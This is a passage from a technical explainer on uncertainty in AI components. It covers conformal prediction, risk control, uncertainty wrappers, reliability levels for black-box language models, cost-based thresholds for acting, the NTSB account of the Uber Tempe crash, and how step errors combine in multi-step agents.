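3. Choose α, the share of misses the company accepts, and take the score at rank ⌈(N+1)(1−α)⌉ as the threshold. The brackets mean rounding up.
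4. For a new invoice, put every date whose score is at or below the threshold into the set.

With N = 99 and α = 0.1, the rank is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If this score is 0.7, the set contains every date to which the reader gives a probability of at least 0.3. On a clear invoice, the reader may give 3 April a probability of 0.98, and the set contains only that date. If an invoice says 03/04/2026 and the reader gives 0.55 to 3 April and 0.43 to 4 March, the set contains both. Over many invoices, the set contains the correct date at least 90% of the time.

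The proof assumes only that the invoices are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. If the score of the new invoice's correct date is ranked together with the 99 held-out scores, it is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, and has a 90% probability of being among the 90 smallest. In that case, at most 89 of the held-out scores are below it, so it can't be higher than the 90th smallest held-out score, and the correct date is in the set. Ties between scores can only raise the probability.

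This argument holds even if the model is poor, but a poor model gives many correct dates a low probability, which raises the threshold and makes the sets larger. If the correct answer is a number, such as a pedestrian's position, the set is a range around the prediction, and motion planners can use that range as a safety margin.

The number of held-out cases limits how strong the guarantee can be. The rank can't exceed N, so α can't be smaller than 1/(N+1). With 99 cases, the company can get at most a 99% guarantee, by setting the threshold to the largest score. A 99.9% guarantee takes at least 999 cases.

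### What the 90% refers to

The 90% is an average over new invoices and over all the held-out samples the company could have drawn, but the company draws only one. If that sample is small, the company's sets can contain the right answer well under 90% of the time. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) calculates that with 50 held-out cases, there is an 11% chance that the sets contain the right answer less than 85% of the time. With 99 cases, the chance is about 6%. The guarantee on the average holds for held-out samples of any size, which *A critical perspective on finite sample conformal prediction theory in medical applications* (2026) notes is an often-cited advantage of conformal prediction.

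*Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a guarantee about the single predictor that engineers have calibrated. Choosing a higher rank is a simple way to get one. If the company uses the 95th smallest of its 99 scores instead of the 90th, it can be 97% confident that the sets will contain the correct date at least 90% of the time. The same calculation underlies the Clopper-Pearson bound. The higher rank also makes the sets larger.

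The 90% is an overall rate, like the reader's 99% accuracy, so it can hide poor results on the handwritten tenth of the invoices. For example, the sets reach exactly 90% if they contain the correct date for 95% of printed invoices and 45% of handwritten ones. The company can calibrate separately for each group it recognises in advance, but it can't get a guarantee for every individual invoice without further assumptions.

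The sets can also contain the correct date less than 90% of the time among cases that the company selects based on the sets themselves. A natural rule is to post a due date whenever its set contains only one date. If 80% of the sets contain one date and all the misses are among them, 12.5% of the posted dates are wrong, even though the sets meet their 90% guarantee. To limit errors among the dates it posts, the company has to calibrate for that error rate directly.

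### Conformal risk control

A set either contains the right answer or misses it, but many failures come in degrees. Suppose the reader also lists the items on an invoice and passes on every item whose confidence value is above a cut-off. The company wants to limit the average share of real items that the list omits. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) extends the conformal method to losses of this kind. It needs a setting λ that makes the system more cautious as it increases, here by lowering the cut-off, and a loss L that never rises as λ increases. If B is the largest possible loss, the engineers choose the smallest λ for which

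$$\frac{L_1(\lambda)+\dots+L_N(\lambda)+B}{N+1}\le\alpha$$

The expected loss on the next case is then at most α, provided the cases are exchangeable and the most cautious setting always keeps the loss within α. In the example, B is 1 because the share of items omitted from the list can't exceed 1. With 99 held-out invoices and α = 0.1, the omitted shares must add up to no more than 9.

The extra B stands for the unknown loss on the next case. If the engineers knew that loss, they could choose the smallest λ that keeps the average over all 100 cases within α. The next case is statistically like the others, so its expected loss at that setting would also be at most α. Since they don't know the actual loss, they assume the worst. This can only lead them to a more cautious setting, which never increases the loss, so the limit still holds. If the loss is 1 when a set misses the right answer and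 0 otherwise, the rule allows nine misses in 99 cases. The threshold is then again the 90th smallest score, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) derives split conformal prediction as this special case.

The guarantee weakens if a more cautious setting can sometimes increase the loss. For m candidate settings and N held-out cases, *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) gives a limit that exceeds α by a term of order √(log m / N). With 100 settings and 1,000 cases, this term is about 0.07 before any constant factor, which is large compared with an α of 0.1. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the proof depends on stability, meaning that adding or removing one case barely changes the loss at the chosen setting. A loss that never rises with caution guarantees stability, but some procedures are stable even when the loss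 can rise.

### Answering only when confident

Raising the confidence threshold can increase the error rate among the answers a system gives, because it may remove a few right answers and no wrong ones. Engineers can still bound this error rate if they fix a threshold, count the errors among the held-out cases above it, and compute a Clopper-Pearson bound from those cases.

The company must not try many thresholds and then report the bound for the one that looks best, because its low error count may be due to luck. It can instead choose the threshold on half of the held-out data and compute the bound on the other half, or divide δ among the thresholds. With four thresholds and a δ of 1.25% for each, the probability that at least one of the four bounds is too low is at most 5%, so the company can use any of the four thresholds.

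Suppose the invoice company checks 9,000 printed invoices, as many as it receives in a month, and gets the following results. The last column is the bound on the error rate times the number of invoices posted.

| Minimum confidence for posting | Posted | Wrong | Sent to a clerk | Upper bound on wrong entries a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,000 | 20 | 0 | 33 |
| 0.95 | 8,400 | 8 | 600 | 17 |
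| 0.99 | 7,500 | 2 | 1,500 | 8.1 |
| 0.999 | 5,000 | 0 | 4,000 | 4.4 |

The reader is allowed 10 wrong entries a month. A minimum confidence of 0.95 let through only 8 errors, but the company can't rule out an average of 17, so it has to choose 0.99. Besides the 1,000 handwritten invoices, a clerk then checks 1,500 printed ones and catches 18 errors. Without good discrimination, the clerk would have to check many more. If the confidence values had no relation to the errors, posting 7,500 invoices would let through about 17 errors instead of 2.

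Conformal risk control can give a weaker guarantee with less work for the clerk. It applies here because raising the confidence threshold never increases the number of wrong entries as a share of all invoices received, posted or not. The method allows up to 9 errors in this sample. A threshold of 0.95 meets that requirement, and the clerk gets only 600 printed invoices. The limit of 10 wrong entries then holds on average over all the held-out samples the company could have drawn, but the method gives no confidence level for the particular sample it used.

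### Uncertainty wrappers

The error rate of a car's sign recogniser depends on rain, darkness and dirt on the lens. A single error bound for all conditions would be too high on a clear day and too low in fog. *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (Kläs and Sembach, 2019) proposed a method that gives a separate bound for each situation. A wrapper is software around the learned component that reports a lower bound, at a stated confidence level, on the probability that the current answer is correct. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022) calls this lower bound certainty.

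Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, explain how the wrapper works. Engineers list factors that affect input quality and measure them, for instance with a rain sensor. An algorithm then builds a decision tree, a series of questions such as "Is it raining?" and "Is the object more than 15 metres away?", which sorts the cases into groups with similar error rates. Engineers count each group's errors on separate held-out data and compute an upper bound on its error rate. While the car is driving, the wrapper answers the questions for the current image and reports the bound for that image's group. It also checks whether the car is somewhere the component was designed to operate, for example by comparing its GPS position with a map of Germany.

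The same answer can thus have very different error bounds. *Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components*, by Kläs and Jöckel, describes a camera system that detects a 50 km/h speed limit in three situations. At a confidence level of 99.99%, the error probability is below 0.2% in the first, below 1.7% in the second and below 100% in the third, which makes the third answer worthless as evidence.

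Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, tested a wrapper on photographs of German traffic signs to which they added realistic rain, haze, dirt and other defects. The recogniser misread 7.89% of the images. When the researchers combined its answers over successive images of the same sign, the wrapper could guarantee, with 99.9% confidence, an error probability of at most 0.72% for 65.9% of cases. A car that required this bound would have no usable answer in the other 34.1%.

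Such bounds take a lot of data. Groß and colleagues required at least 200 held-out cases in each group, but even 200 cases without an error cannot support a bound below 3.4% at 99.9% confidence. A bound of 0.72% takes more than 950 error-free cases. The cases should also be independent, but the researchers found strong dependence between errors on successive images of the same sign. The held-out images came from 392 approaches to a sign, each used with 28 sets of conditions and ten images per set. The counts therefore overstate the evidence, and the true confidence level may be below 99.9%. Still, the wrapper never underestimated the error rate on the test images.

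The same problem is more pronounced in a medical application. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) applies wrappers to networks that identify types of white blood cell. The held-out data contained 2.3 million measurements from only 33 people. A network may misclassify thousands of cells from one unusual blood sample, and 33 people are a small group for estimating how often that happens.

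The study also shows how to turn error bounds for single answers into bounds on a total. Suppose a network assigns 1,000 cells to the type a doctor is interested in, each with an error probability of at most 1%, and 9,000 cells to other types, each with an error probability of at most 0.2%. On average, at least 990 cells in the first group and at most 18 in the second are of the type the doctor is interested in. The expected number of cells of that type is therefore between 990 and 1,018.

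Decision trees make wrappers easy for experts to check, but they create sudden jumps in the reported bound. If a tree separates pedestrians at 15 metres, the bound can change sharply between 14.9 and 15.1 metres, although the image hardly changes. Gerber and colleagues tried five kinds of model whose output changes more gradually. All of them smoothed the jumps, but they were harder to interpret and slower to run, and some measures of accuracy got worse.

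A wrapper puts an upper bound on the probability that a single answer is wrong, while conformal prediction gives a set of answers and bounds how often the set misses the right one. Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) compared the two in *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* and found the wrapper's error estimates the most reliable for single answers. For sets, a combination of both methods worked best, because its sets adapted better to the difficulty of each case and its success rates varied less across different kinds of case.

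### A reliability level for black-box language models

When a language model's token probabilities are hidden, the score that conformal prediction needs can be computed from repeated samples. Mouzouni has the model answer each question ten times and ranks the different answers by how often they occur. The score of a held-out question is the rank of the highest-ranked acceptable answer, so it is 1 if the most common answer is acceptable.

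The reliability level is the number of held-out questions with a score of 1, divided by one more than the total number of held-out questions. This is the highest guarantee for which the conformal set contains only the most common answer. For example, if 474 of 500 questions have a score of 1, the reliability level is 474/501, or 94.6%. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1 with a 90% target for the sets. Mouzouni also tested two smaller versions of GPT-4.1, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Small. These models all date from early 2025, so the scores illustrate the method rather than what current models can do.

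| Benchmark | Held-out questions | Reliability level | 95% lower bound | Sets with an acceptable answer | Sets with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 500 | 94.6% | 92.9% | 95.6% | 0% |
| TruthfulQA (open questions) | 408 | 96.8% | 95.3% | 97.6% | 0% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 500 | 83.4% | 80.6% | 83.8% | 88.6% |
| BigBench (film recommendations) | 125 | 75.4% | 68.9% | 79.2% | 89.6% |
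| HumanEval (programming) | 82 | 69.9% | 61.4% | 70.7% | 72.0% |

Despite its name, the reliability level is an estimate, not a bound. In Mouzouni's calculations, it overstates the true accuracy of the most common answer 40% to 47% of the time. A company that needs a lower bound on accuracy should use the Clopper-Pearson bound in the fourth column. This bound is less than two points below the reliability level for GSM8K, but 8.5 points below it for HumanEval, which has far fewer held-out questions.

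On the last three benchmarks, the sets contain an acceptable answer less than 90% of the time because the model sometimes never produces one. On 26.8% of the HumanEval problems, for example, none of 20 attempts passed the tests. Mouzouni therefore adds a warning, "none of the sampled answers", as the last candidate. The guarantee becomes that, at least 90% of the time, the set contains either an acceptable answer or a correct warning that the model never sampled one.

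This guarantee holds but can be nearly useless. On the last three benchmarks, the method has to include the two highest-ranked candidates in every set. If all ten samples agree, the second candidate is the warning, so even unanimous, correct answers come with one. On MMLU, 98% of the sets meet the guarantee, but 88.6% contain a warning, so a company that sent every such case to a person would automate only about 11% of cases.

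Small changes in which questions are held out can also switch the method from one behaviour to the other. Mouzouni randomly split the questions into held-out and test questions 100 times. For GPT-4.1-nano on GSM8K, whose reliability level of 89.8% is very close to the 90% target, the sets needed one candidate in 82 of the splits and two in the other 18. For the other five combinations of model and benchmark, the number never changed.

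The quality of the labels matters as much here as it does for stop signs. For four of the benchmarks, the labels came from unit tests or answer keys, but on TruthfulQA GPT-4.1 judged the answers, including its own, without reference answers. Its 96.8% therefore measures how often it accepted its own answers. Mouzouni tested this kind of judging on benchmarks with answer keys or unit tests and found that GPT-4.1 accepted between 38% and 94% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the benchmark. On HumanEval, it accepted 91.5% of its own programs, although only 64.6% passed the tests. Changing the rank or confidence level cannot correct for such labeling errors.

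A reliability level applies to a model with particular settings. GPT-5 mini did worse than the older GPT-4.1 on all five benchmarks when Mouzouni limited each output, including the model's reasoning, to 512 tokens. Saving money by taking fewer samples is also difficult, because a rule that stops once it has established the most common answer at 95% confidence needs at least 53 samples, even if they all agree.

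Mouzouni tested single questions with single answers. According to Lin and colleagues, researchers developed almost all existing methods for measuring the uncertainty of language models for this setting. When an agent works through a task in many steps, the steps of one run depend on each other, just as the images of one traffic sign do. The exchangeable unit is then the whole run, so 500 held-out cases means 500 complete runs that someone has checked.

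## How deterministic components receive and use uncertainty

When engineers connect a learned component to a deterministic one, they have to decide what the learned component passes on and what the receiver does with it. In the simplest case, the learned component passes an answer without any uncertainty information and the receiver accepts it, which is how nearly all of the phone apps in the GPS study used location. A receiver that gets uncertainty information can also substitute a default value, leave a wider safety margin, ask a question or hand the case to a person.

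### What passes between the components

Take the invoice with the due date 03/04/2026 again. The reader can pass its result to the payment system in several forms.

| What passes | Example | What the payment system can do |
|---|---|---|
| A bare answer | 3 April | Pay on 3 April |
| An answer with a confidence value | 3 April, 0.55 | Hold the payment because 0.55 is too low |
| A set of answers | 3 April or 4 March | Pay by 4 March, or ask the supplier which date is right |
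| A distribution | 3 April 0.55, 4 March 0.43, other dates 0.02 | Compare the expected cost of each payment date |

The set is enough to avoid a late payment, since 4 March is on time under both readings. The distribution also shows whether paying early is worth it. Suppose a late payment costs €40 and paying a month early costs €5 in lost interest. Ignoring the other dates, paying on 3 April costs an average of about €17 (0.43 × €40), while paying on 4 March costs about €3 (0.55 × €5).

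Probabilities can also help when one agent reports to another. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* reports that agents did better in a maze-solving task when they passed each other calibrated probabilities for the possible actions than when they passed only the action they proposed. The proposed action alone loses information because two agents may prefer the same action for different reasons.

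A full distribution can be too large to send, so a component can send a summary instead. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), agents search a grid together. In one format, an agent sends the most probable cell and the entropy of its distribution. In another, it sends the entropy and the five most probable cells with their probabilities.

The receiver also needs to know what to expect when the learned component can't answer. *The Large Cancer Assistant (LCA)* (2026), a framework for decision support in cancer care, gives each module a contract that fixes its output type, such as a distribution over a fixed list of classes. The contract also lists the input conditions under which the module returns no answer. Without such a list, a program may treat an empty result as a zero or a "no".

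A ledger either posts a payment or doesn't, so some component has to turn probabilities into a decision. If the reader passes on only its most likely date, it effectively makes that decision without information about late fees.

### Costs and the threshold for acting

Suppose a system can either act on an output or hold back, for instance by sending the case to a person. If the output is wrong with probability p, acting costs p times the cost of an error on average. Acting is therefore cheaper when

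$$p\,C_{\text{error}} < C_{\text{hold}}, \quad\text{or}\quad p < \frac{C_{\text{hold}}}{C_{\text{error}}}$$

If a wrong ledger entry costs the invoice company €200 and a clerk's check costs €2, the company should post an invoice without a check when the probability of an error is below 1%. With a calibrated reader, that means a confidence value above 0.99.

The company can test this threshold on the 9,000 printed invoices it checked earlier. The next table sorts them by confidence value and gives the average loss from posting them unchecked.

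| Confidence value | Invoices | Wrong | Loss per invoice if posted | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.95 | 600 | 12 | €4.00 | Clerk |
| 0.95 to 0.99 | 900 | 6 | €1.33 | Post |
| 0.99 to 0.999 | 2,500 | 2 | €0.16 | Post |
| 0.999 or more | 5,000 | 0 | €0 | Post |

Confidence values between 0.95 and 0.99 imply an error rate of 1% to 5%, but the measured rate is 0.67%. If the company relied on the implied rates, it would pay clerks €1,800 to prevent €1,200 of losses. Based on the measured rates, it should lower the threshold to 0.95.

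The company has two reasons to hesitate. First, that row contains only six errors, and the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 1.3%. At that rate, a clerk would be cheaper. Second, the company's failure budget allows the reader 10 wrong entries a month, and the company could show that the reader met this budget only with a threshold of 0.99. The cost rule minimises average expense but doesn't limit the number of errors, so a company with a failure budget has to use the stricter of the two thresholds.

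The threshold should also depend on how much an error on the invoice would cost. If an error on a large invoice would cost €2,000, the company should post the invoice only when the error probability is below 0.1%. If an error on a small invoice would cost €20, the company can accept an error probability of 10%.

The formula assumes that holding back removes the error. If the clerk catches only half of the errors, a check is worth €2 only when the error probability is above 2%. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend intervening when the expected gain exceeds the cost, which is not always when the risk is highest. A clerk can stop a doubtful payment that is still in a queue, but may be unable to recover one the bank has already sent, even if both are equally likely to be wrong.

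In a car, the cautious response is often to brake, but braking hard for an obstacle that isn't there can cause a rear-end collision.

### Four patterns for an uncertain number

Some components need a number and can respond to uncertainty by choosing a more cautious one. Groß and colleagues studied this in their 2022 work on architectural patterns, using a controller that keeps a vehicle a safe distance from the one in front.

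The safe distance is the follower's stopping distance minus the leader's braking distance. If tyre grip limits the leader's braking, its braking distance at speed v is

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

where μ is the friction coefficient of the road and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 70 km/h, the leader needs about 24 metres to stop at a friction of 0.8, a typical value for dry asphalt. At 1.1, the highest value the researchers allowed, it needs only 17.5 metres. Underestimating friction is therefore the dangerous error, because the leader can then stop sooner than the follower expects. Overestimating it only makes the follower leave a larger gap than necessary.

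A traditional controller always assumes the worst case, 1.1. Groß and colleagues replaced this constant with the estimate of a learned component. The component can pass one friction value with the probability that it is too low, or a distribution that gives this probability for every possible value. The acceptable probability can be fixed, or it can depend on the situation. These two choices give four patterns:

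- An uncertainty supervisor receives a single value. If the probability that it is too low exceeds a fixed threshold, the supervisor replaces it with 1.1.
- An adaptive uncertainty supervisor does the same with a threshold that depends on the situation.
- A safety margin selector receives the distribution and picks the lowest friction value whose probability of being too low is acceptable.
- An adaptive safety margin selector combines the distribution with a threshold that depends on the situation.

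Suppose the component's best estimate of friction is 0.60, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 0.05. It passes on a cautious value of 0.80. The true friction has about a 3 in 100,000 chance of being higher. If only 1 in 100,000 is acceptable, a supervisor discards the estimate and uses 1.1. A margin selector can instead use 0.814, which just meets the requirement.

Groß and colleagues simulated the patterns in many situations. They accepted a probability of 1 in 100,000 when a driver was supervising and 1 in a million otherwise. The table shows the average safe distance for a follower that reacts within 0.1 seconds.

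| Source of the friction value | Average safe distance |
|---|---|
| Worst case, always 1.1 | 14.67 m |
| Learned estimate with one uncertainty for all situations | 13.73 m |
| Single value, fixed threshold | 12.65 m |
| Single value, adapted threshold | 12.31 m |
| Distribution, fixed threshold | 10.64 m |
| Distribution, adapted threshold | 10.36 m |

Passing a distribution instead of a single value reduced the distance by about 2 metres. Adapting the threshold reduced it by only about 0.3 metres, partly because, for normally distributed errors, going from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million raises the margin only from about 4.3 to 4.8 standard deviations. The best pattern reduced the distance by 4.3 metres, or 29%. With a human-like reaction time of 0.8 seconds, the distance was longer, so the same 4.3-metre reduction was only 13%.

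These figures come from a simulation with assumed distributions of weather, speed and estimation error, so they are useful for comparing the patterns but do not show that any is safe on a road. The assumption that errors are normally distributed matters most, because the thresholds depend on very rare errors. By the counting rule in the previous section, confirming a failure rate of 1 in a million at 95% confidence would take about 3 million independent cases without a failure. An inaccurate component may bring no benefit. With a true friction of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1, none of the patterns improved on the worst case.

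Engineers could also abuse an adaptive threshold by dividing driving into so many rare situations that each one appears to need little protection. The road-vehicle safety standard ISO 26262 warns against situation lists so detailed that they inappropriately lower the required level of safety.

Controllers usually have several uncertain inputs. Engineers can divide the acceptable probability of failure among them, but applying a separate threshold to each input loses information that a joint calculation would keep.

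### Ambiguity and missing knowledge

The ambiguous due date and the unfamiliar invoice layout can have the same confidence value but need different responses. The supplier can settle the date. The supplier has nothing to clarify about the layout, so the system should instead retrieve more information, such as the purchase order, or hand the invoice to a clerk.

Retrieval can reveal a conflict between sources. If the purchase order gives €1,480 and the reader extracted €1,840, the system already has both amounts, and more documents may not settle which is right. Lin and colleagues recommend retrieval when knowledge is missing, and comparison or escalation to a person when sources disagree.

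A system can decide whether to ask for help by counting the answers in a set of possible answers. Lin and colleagues describe KnowNo, a method that uses conformal prediction to build a set of possible next actions for a robot. The robot proceeds if the set contains one action and asks for help if it contains several. However, the robot can't tell from the set's size why it is uncertain. The instruction may be ambiguous, or the task may be difficult for the robot's model, in which case asking what the person wants won't help.

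Systems with several possible responses need several thresholds, and engineers have to calibrate them together. One system in Lin and colleagues' survey answers a question directly if the estimated risk is low, retrieves documents if it is higher, and gives no answer if the risk remains too high after retrieval. The retrieval branch receives only the questions too difficult to answer directly, so its error rate on a random sample of questions would underestimate its error rate in use.

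### A controller that combines the evidence

A more ambitious design would keep probabilities throughout the system. Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026) propose this in *Position* for systems in which a controller coordinates several language models and tools. The controller holds a probability distribution over something that matters for the task, such as whether a program will pass its tests, and treats every message from a component as evidence about it. The components themselves don't have to output full distributions.

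The controller updates its distribution with Bayes' rule. If r(y) is the current probability of outcome y, and component i sends message z, then

$$r_{\text{new}}(y) \propto r(y)\,P_i(z\mid y)^{\alpha_i}$$

The term P<sub>i</sub>(z | y) is the probability that component i would send message z if the outcome were y. Engineers can estimate it from past tasks with known outcomes. The exponent α<sub>i</sub> reduces the effect of evidence from components that are unreliable or repeat one another.

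Suppose a program has a 50% chance of passing its tests. A reviewing agent finds no fault in 90% of programs that pass and in 45% of those that fail. If it finds no fault in this one, the odds of passing double, and the probability rises to 67%. If the controller asks the same model again, gets the same reply and treats it as independent evidence, the odds double again and the probability rises to 80%. But if the second reply only repeats the first, it adds no evidence, and the probability should stay at 67%. The controller can get this result by raising the likelihood ratio of each reply, which is 2, to the power 0.5 before multiplying.

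The controller then chooses the action with the best expected result, and it requests more evidence only if that is worth the cost. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the invoice reader has misread an invoice. Posting the invoice costs €4 on average, and sending it to a clerk costs €2. A second reader costs €0.10 and agrees with 99% of right readings and 20% of wrong ones. If the company posts the invoice when the readers agree and otherwise sends it to a clerk, the average cost is about €0.95, so the second reading is worth buying. If the second reader repeated every error of the first, agreement would not make an error less likely, and the company should send the invoice straight to the clerk.

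The main practical objection is that someone must supply the probabilities of the messages. This is feasible for a reply such as "no fault found", but much harder for a page of free text whose meaning depends on the conversation. Papamarkou and colleagues suggest learning the relation between messages and outcomes from past tasks and recalibrating it regularly. This requires tasks with known outcomes, and the relation can shift when the model or the tasks change. Dependent messages also make the controller overconfident unless engineers choose suitable exponents. Calculating the exact value of further evidence can take too much computation, so the paper recommends looking only one step ahead or using a learned approximation.

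Papamarkou and colleagues offer design patterns but no experiment comparing such a controller with ordinary prompts and workflows. They acknowledge that simple methods work well for short, low-stakes tasks, and that there is little evidence these methods suffer from lacking explicit probabilities. The case for their design is stronger for long tasks where errors have serious consequences, but it still needs testing.

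Even correct probabilities can omit information that a decision needs. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives the example of two agents checking whether a delivery matches an order. One knows only which connector type the customer ordered, and the other knows only which type the warehouse delivered. If there are two equally likely types, each agent correctly reports a 50% chance of a match. Combining their reports still gives 50%, although sharing the types themselves would show whether they match.

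In an experiment with more product details, combining the agents' probability reports gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases. When the agents passed on the specifications instead, a language model got all 60 right. Two of the three models tested had reported exact probabilities, so for them the loss in accuracy came from sending probabilities rather than specifications.

A controller can combine probability reports without seeing the underlying observations if those observations are independent given the true outcome and any shared information. Suppose a machine has a 50% chance of being faulty, and three sensors that are each right 70% of the time all indicate a fault. If their errors are independent, the odds of a fault are (0.7/0.3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, a probability of 93%. Averaging the three reports would give only 70%. If all three reports also use the result of the same inspection,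 the controller has to correct for counting it three times.

### Changing classifications in the Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, a vehicle with Uber's experimental automated driving system struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s *Vehicle Automation Report* on the crash records how the system classified her and what path it predicted for her.

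| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between stationary and the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
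| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system predicted an object's path from its class and its earlier positions, but a fixed rule dropped the earlier positions from the calculation whenever the class changed. It also treated objects classified as "other" as stationary, and it expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to move along that lane. The pedestrian's successive positions were evidence that she was crossing the road, but the system dropped that evidence each time it reclassified her.

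Uber's system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. A rule then delayed braking for one second so that the system could check the hazard or the operator could take over. Uber had introduced this delay because false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. After that second, the system could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits. Its design did not allow hard braking merely to reduce the force of a collision, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

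By a rough calculation, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 45 mph within the system's limits on braking force and on how quickly that force could build up. It still had enough room 2.5 seconds before impact, when it was about 48 metres away, but it was only about 22 metres away when the system recognised the emergency.

Passing probabilities for several classes might have made the predictions less erratic, but the planner also needed rules for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, which the system's design did not account for. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes, and it removed the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than 4 seconds before the original time of impact. That version contained other improvements, so the simulation doesn't show how much each change contributed.

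The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* identifies the operator's failure to monitor the road while distracted by a phone as the probable cause of the crash, not these rules. It lists Uber's inadequate risk assessment and ineffective oversight of operators among the contributing factors. The system relied on the operator to take over in an emergency, but the operator looked back at the road only about a second before impact.

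### Smoothing over time

Engineers can combine successive outputs to make a system less sensitive to momentary errors and its fallbacks less frequent. Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024) note in *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* that the uncertainty of a single output is often so high that a system relying on it alone would take remedial action too frequently.

A common method is a Bayesian filter, which updates a probability as each observation arrives. If s<sub>t</sub> is the true state at time t, such as "obstacle" or "no obstacle", and o<sub>t</sub> is the detector's output, then

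$$P(s_t\mid o_{1:t}) \propto P(o_t\mid s_t)\sum_{s_{t-1}}P(s_t\mid s_{t-1})\,P(s_{t-1}\mid o_{1:t-1})$$

The sum carries the previous probability forward and allows for a change in the state. The term before it adds the new evidence. *Sequential Probabilistic Uncertainty Estimation for Parallel Multi-Agent Reasoning Systems* (2026) applies the same idea to groups of language-model agents. It treats their outputs in each round as noisy observations of an underlying belief about whether their solution is correct.

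Suppose a detector reports an obstacle in 90% of images that contain one and in 10% of images that don't. If the probability of an obstacle starts at 50% and the scene doesn't change, two detections raise it to 98.8%. If the detector then reports no obstacle in the third image, the probability falls to 90%, and another detection brings it back to 98.8%. One contradictory output weakens the earlier evidence without erasing it, unlike the reclassifications in Tempe.

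This calculation assumes that the detector's errors in successive images are independent, but they rarely are. Dirt on the lens that looks like an obstacle in one image will probably look like one in the next. If the probability of a false detection in one image is 10%, the probability of three in a row is 0.1% when errors are independent, but still 10% when the same dirt affects all three images.

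If any two of n outputs have errors with correlation ρ, their average is only as informative as the average of

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent outputs. With a correlation of 0.5, ten images are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and even a thousand images are worth less than 2. A filter that treats them as independent will report far too much confidence.

Waiting for more images also delays the car's response. A filter that needs five images at ten images a second takes half a second, and a car at 45 mph travels about 10 metres in that time.

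According to Lin and colleagues, harmless formatting choices in agents can cause spikes in uncertainty measures based on token probabilities, and some smoothing methods try to separate these spikes from a lasting decline in reliability. But a lasting decline may begin with a single mistake, because the agent bases its next steps on its own earlier output. Engineers therefore have to test the smoothing method on complete sequences of steps to obtain a valid error bound for a smoothed value.

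## Why confidence in each step does not give confidence in the whole task

Suppose the invoice company uses an agent to settle disputes with suppliers. A dispute takes 50 steps, such as opening an email, looking up a purchase order or correcting a ledger entry, and the agent gets each step right 99% of the time. The usual calculation multiplies the step accuracies:

$$0.99^{50}\approx 0.605$$

By this calculation, the agent settles about 60% of disputes without an error. But the multiplication is valid only if errors in different steps are independent, and they rarely are in an agent, because each step builds on what the agent has already read and done.

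### The limits when dependence is unknown

If an agent handles 100 disputes of 50 steps each, and each step is 99% accurate, then each step goes wrong in one dispute, which makes 50 errors in total. If all 50 errors fall in the same dispute, perhaps because the agent opened the wrong supplier's file at the start, the other 99 disputes are free of errors. If every error falls in a different dispute, only 50 disputes are free of errors. The step accuracies are the same in both cases, but the success rate is 99% in the first and 50% in the second.

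No pattern of errors can go beyond these limits. A task can't succeed more often than its least accurate step. The share of tasks with at least one error also can't exceed the sum of the steps' error rates, since that sum counts every faulty task at least once. For T steps with success probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_T$, this gives the Fréchet bounds:

$$\max\Big(0,\;1-\sum_{t=1}^{T}(1-p_t)\Big)\;\le\;P(\text{all steps succeed})\;\le\;\min_t p_t$$

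With 100 steps at 99%, the lower limit is 0, so the step accuracies alone guarantee nothing about the task.

The lower limit is the additive rule that engineers use for failure budgets. When the total allowed failure rate is small, this rule is only slightly stricter than assuming independence. If 95% of 50-step disputes have to succeed, the additive rule lets each step fail 0.1% of the time, while assuming independence would allow about 0.103%.

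The error rates of conformal sets add up in the same way. If an agent builds a set with a 90% guarantee at each of ten steps, each set can miss the right answer 10% of the time. These rates add up to 100%, so the guarantees allow at least one set to miss in every run. Lin and colleagues describe a method that avoids this by calibrating the thresholds for all stages of a pipeline together.

### Calibrated steps and a coin

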